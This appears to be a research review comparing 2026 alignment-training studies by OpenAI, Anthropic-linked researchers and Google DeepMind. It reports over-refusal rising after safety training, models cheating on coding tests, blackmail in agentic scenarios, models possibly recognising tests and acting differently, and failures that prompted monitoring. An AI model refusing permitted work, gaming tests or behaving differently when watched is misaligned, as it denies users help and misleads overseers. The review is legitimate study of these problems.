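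OpenAI had less success with documents. In March 2026, its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well in difficult situations, one on the same number about AI systems that choose badly, and one on neither set. It then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order. On most chat tests, the two versions trained on documents scored about the same, and on tests with tools the three averages did not differ significantly.

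The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI left out safety training after the documents to isolate the documents' effect, and Li and colleagues also found that documents worked much less well without suitable chats. OpenAI's documents also differed, describing fictional choices without explaining the principles of the model's own spec. But documents have also worked with little further safety training. In one experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, documents about the constitution and stories about good AI systems, followed by ordinary chats, cut Claude's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The kind of document is therefore a more likely explanation for the difference than the lack of suitable chats, though no one has tested both kinds on the same model.

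### Rewarding good answers to difficult conversations

OpenAI's more encouraging result came from training without special documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for its own good answers instead of giving it answers to imitate. A language model wrote the training conversations, with instructions to include competing values, uncertain facts or pressure from the user. Each conversation tested one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, in one of 12 subject areas.

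In one conversation, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease and can't find a study the assistant cited earlier. The criteria for a good answer include withdrawing the claim, not inventing sources and offering only claims the user can check. Hard cases like this made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and OpenAI's standard data made up the rest. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same computing power, but trained only on the standard data.

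The new model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 tests built separately from the training data, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The reported error bars reflect variation between test questions, but not how much the results would vary if OpenAI repeated the training.

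Two further models were used to test transfer between subject areas. All of the first model's hard cases concerned health. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health, significantly on 14, and did significantly worse on one. In a test with programming problems that can be solved only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The second model had no hard cases from health or science, but it still improved on health tests, including some that used criteria written by physicians.

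This is much broader transfer than López-Ávila and colleagues found after training on political refusals, where a surge in over-refusal could explain most of the apparent gain. But truthfulness about a medical study and honesty about a computer program call for much the same habit, even though the topics differ. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and treat it as part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits influence many kinds of behaviour. Their data give that hypothesis modest support. Across 13 OpenAI models, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only 0.11, although the trait score had a correlation of 0.84 with a public test of deception.

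As another control, OpenAI trained a model on the same difficult conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the traits improved results on seven. Anthropic's attempt to train on difficult advice also failed when it left out the final rewrite. In both companies' experiments, training on hard cases carried over only when the answers or rewards reflected the intended principle. If human reviewers judged the same conversations by which answer seemed more helpful, their votes might teach a model little about the traits.

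Greater caution accounts for part of the gain. The new model refused 23.9% of the requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When OpenAI compared the two models only on requests that neither had refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, and the average gain across all 20 was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. That average overstates how far the training carried over, because seven of the tests measured the same traits as the training data. The mean gain was about 0.20 on those seven and 0.06 on the other 13. With refusals excluded, the two models scored almost the same on tests of scheming and of deception in the model's written reasoning.

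### Google DeepMind's attempt with Gemini

A third developer, Google DeepMind, has tried to reproduce the main ideas. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes its experiments with Gemini 3 Flash. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote and revised training conversations, each a single exchange in which the assistant gives difficult advice. The researchers then used four tests unlike the training data. In two, the model had tools and could break rules to reach a goal. In the third, a simulated therapy client tried to get it to confirm delusions. In the fourth, an AI auditor spent five turns trying to make it violate a chosen trait.

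Training on the chats improved results on all four tests, by amounts the researchers call mild to significant. This result, from a different company's model, supports Anthropic's finding that training on advice in chat can change how a model behaves when it uses tools. Midtraining on documents helped on most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts, many of which badly damaged the model's general abilities.

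Google DeepMind also tried preference pairs, which most of the other experiments leave out. In this comparison, the only direct one available, learning which answer is worse added little to learning from a good answer. For each prompt, a model instructed to show the trait wrote the winning answer, and a model without those instructions wrote the losing one. Ordinary DPO mostly made the losing answers extremely improbable without making the winning ones more likely, which the DPO loss permits because it depends only on the margin between the two. A modified version of DPO that limits this effect sometimes did slightly better than imitation, but not consistently, and it was harder to keep stable, so the researchers decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

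In an early experiment, the developers wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and trained it on examples where it did so. The model began asking for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?" Every example was reasonable, but the dataset contained too few clear requests to show when a question was unnecessary. Harmless boundary prompts solve the same problem in refusal training. In training on difficult advice, mixing in ordinary conversations helped prevent similar strange behaviour.

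Leaving tools out of the new data also made some models worse at using them. A model that fails to take a harmful action because it uses tools poorly can look like one that declined on principle, so a developer who measures only misconduct could mistake the lost skill for better judgement.

Habits of style carried over too. Many of the AI-written training answers opened by validating the user's feelings, and the researchers suspected that this encouraged the model to accept delusions. Removing those examples and retraining reduced such openings from 26% to 20% of the model's answers but had no clear effect on how often the model confirmed a delusion. A model can pick up a trait from its training data without the trait showing up in the score its developer tracks, and filtering out the obvious examples removes only part of it.

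### Whether the effect survives later training

Developers rarely stop training a model after safety training, so the safety behaviour also has to last through later training. De la Fuente and Conmy took two of the Qwen models released by Li and colleagues and fine-tuned them further on harmless, unrelated prompts with Qwen's own answers. The model trained only on chats lost up to 88% of its reduction in misconduct, while the one first trained on the documents lost up to 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between the models is only suggestive, but ordinary training clearly weakened the safety behaviour in both.

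Further training can erase the benefit of training on documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 77% on a test of compassion for animals after training on documents about the subject, compared with 40% after training on example conversations. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

Kutasov and colleagues report the opposite, that the benefits of documents and good chats lasted through reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it continued to reinforce what the documents and chats had taught. The other two experiments used unrelated later training, which is a harder test of whether the benefits last.

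De la Fuente and Conmy found that the models from *Model Spec Midtraining* had also become worse at GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They traced the decline to training answers written by a different model, Claude, whose style of reasoning differed from Qwen's. Mixing Qwen's own answers to ordinary prompts into the safety training restored most of the lost accuracy and kept misconduct low. Training on those answers afterwards also restored accuracy, but it weakened the safety behaviour. If this holds more widely, developers should train on edge cases and ordinary cases together rather than one after the other.

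OpenAI tested a more hostile kind of later training by fine-tuning models to give bad medical advice. On three tests outside medicine, the average score fell by 0.10 for the model trained on beneficial traits and by 0.36 for a comparison model. But the comparison model had not gone through any reinforcement learning, so the smaller drop might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than training on beneficial traits in particular.

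### Tests that models may recognise

A model that recognises a test may behave well during it and differently elsewhere. Training on hard cases could make this more likely, since a dataset full of ethical dilemmas may teach a model to recognise dilemmas written by researchers. OpenAI says its document experiments did not control for this. The Claude models that Kutasov and colleagues used had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they can't have read about it, but they could still have noticed that a situation was artificial.

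One way to reduce the problem is to test on real conversations. Of the 53 tests that Jagadeesh and colleagues used, 16 drew on data from actual use of OpenAI's products. The model trained on beneficial traits did better than the baseline on 14 of those 16, so its improvement isn't limited to artificial prompts. But its average gain on the 16 was only 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37 (calculated from the overall average of 9.1). Some of that difference could be due to the model recognizing tests, and some could arise because real conversations may give it fewer chances to go wrong.

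Well-known tests also lose their value as developers train against them. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), researchers repeated published scenarios about blackmail and corporate espionage with four recent models from three companies. None took the harmful action in a handful of runs under ordinary prompting. The researchers attribute this to how long the scenarios have been public, and call for harder, less widely known tests. This small number of runs can't rule out occasional failures, and can't show whether the models learned a general principle or just how to handle these scenarios.

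Models can still fail in less familiar situations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched simulated workplaces for new kinds of failure and found harmful conduct in recent models from several developers. They caution that, because they deliberately searched for failures, their rates are a poor guide to how often such failures happen in practice.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) also reports failures that existing tests had not captured. They appeared during limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.
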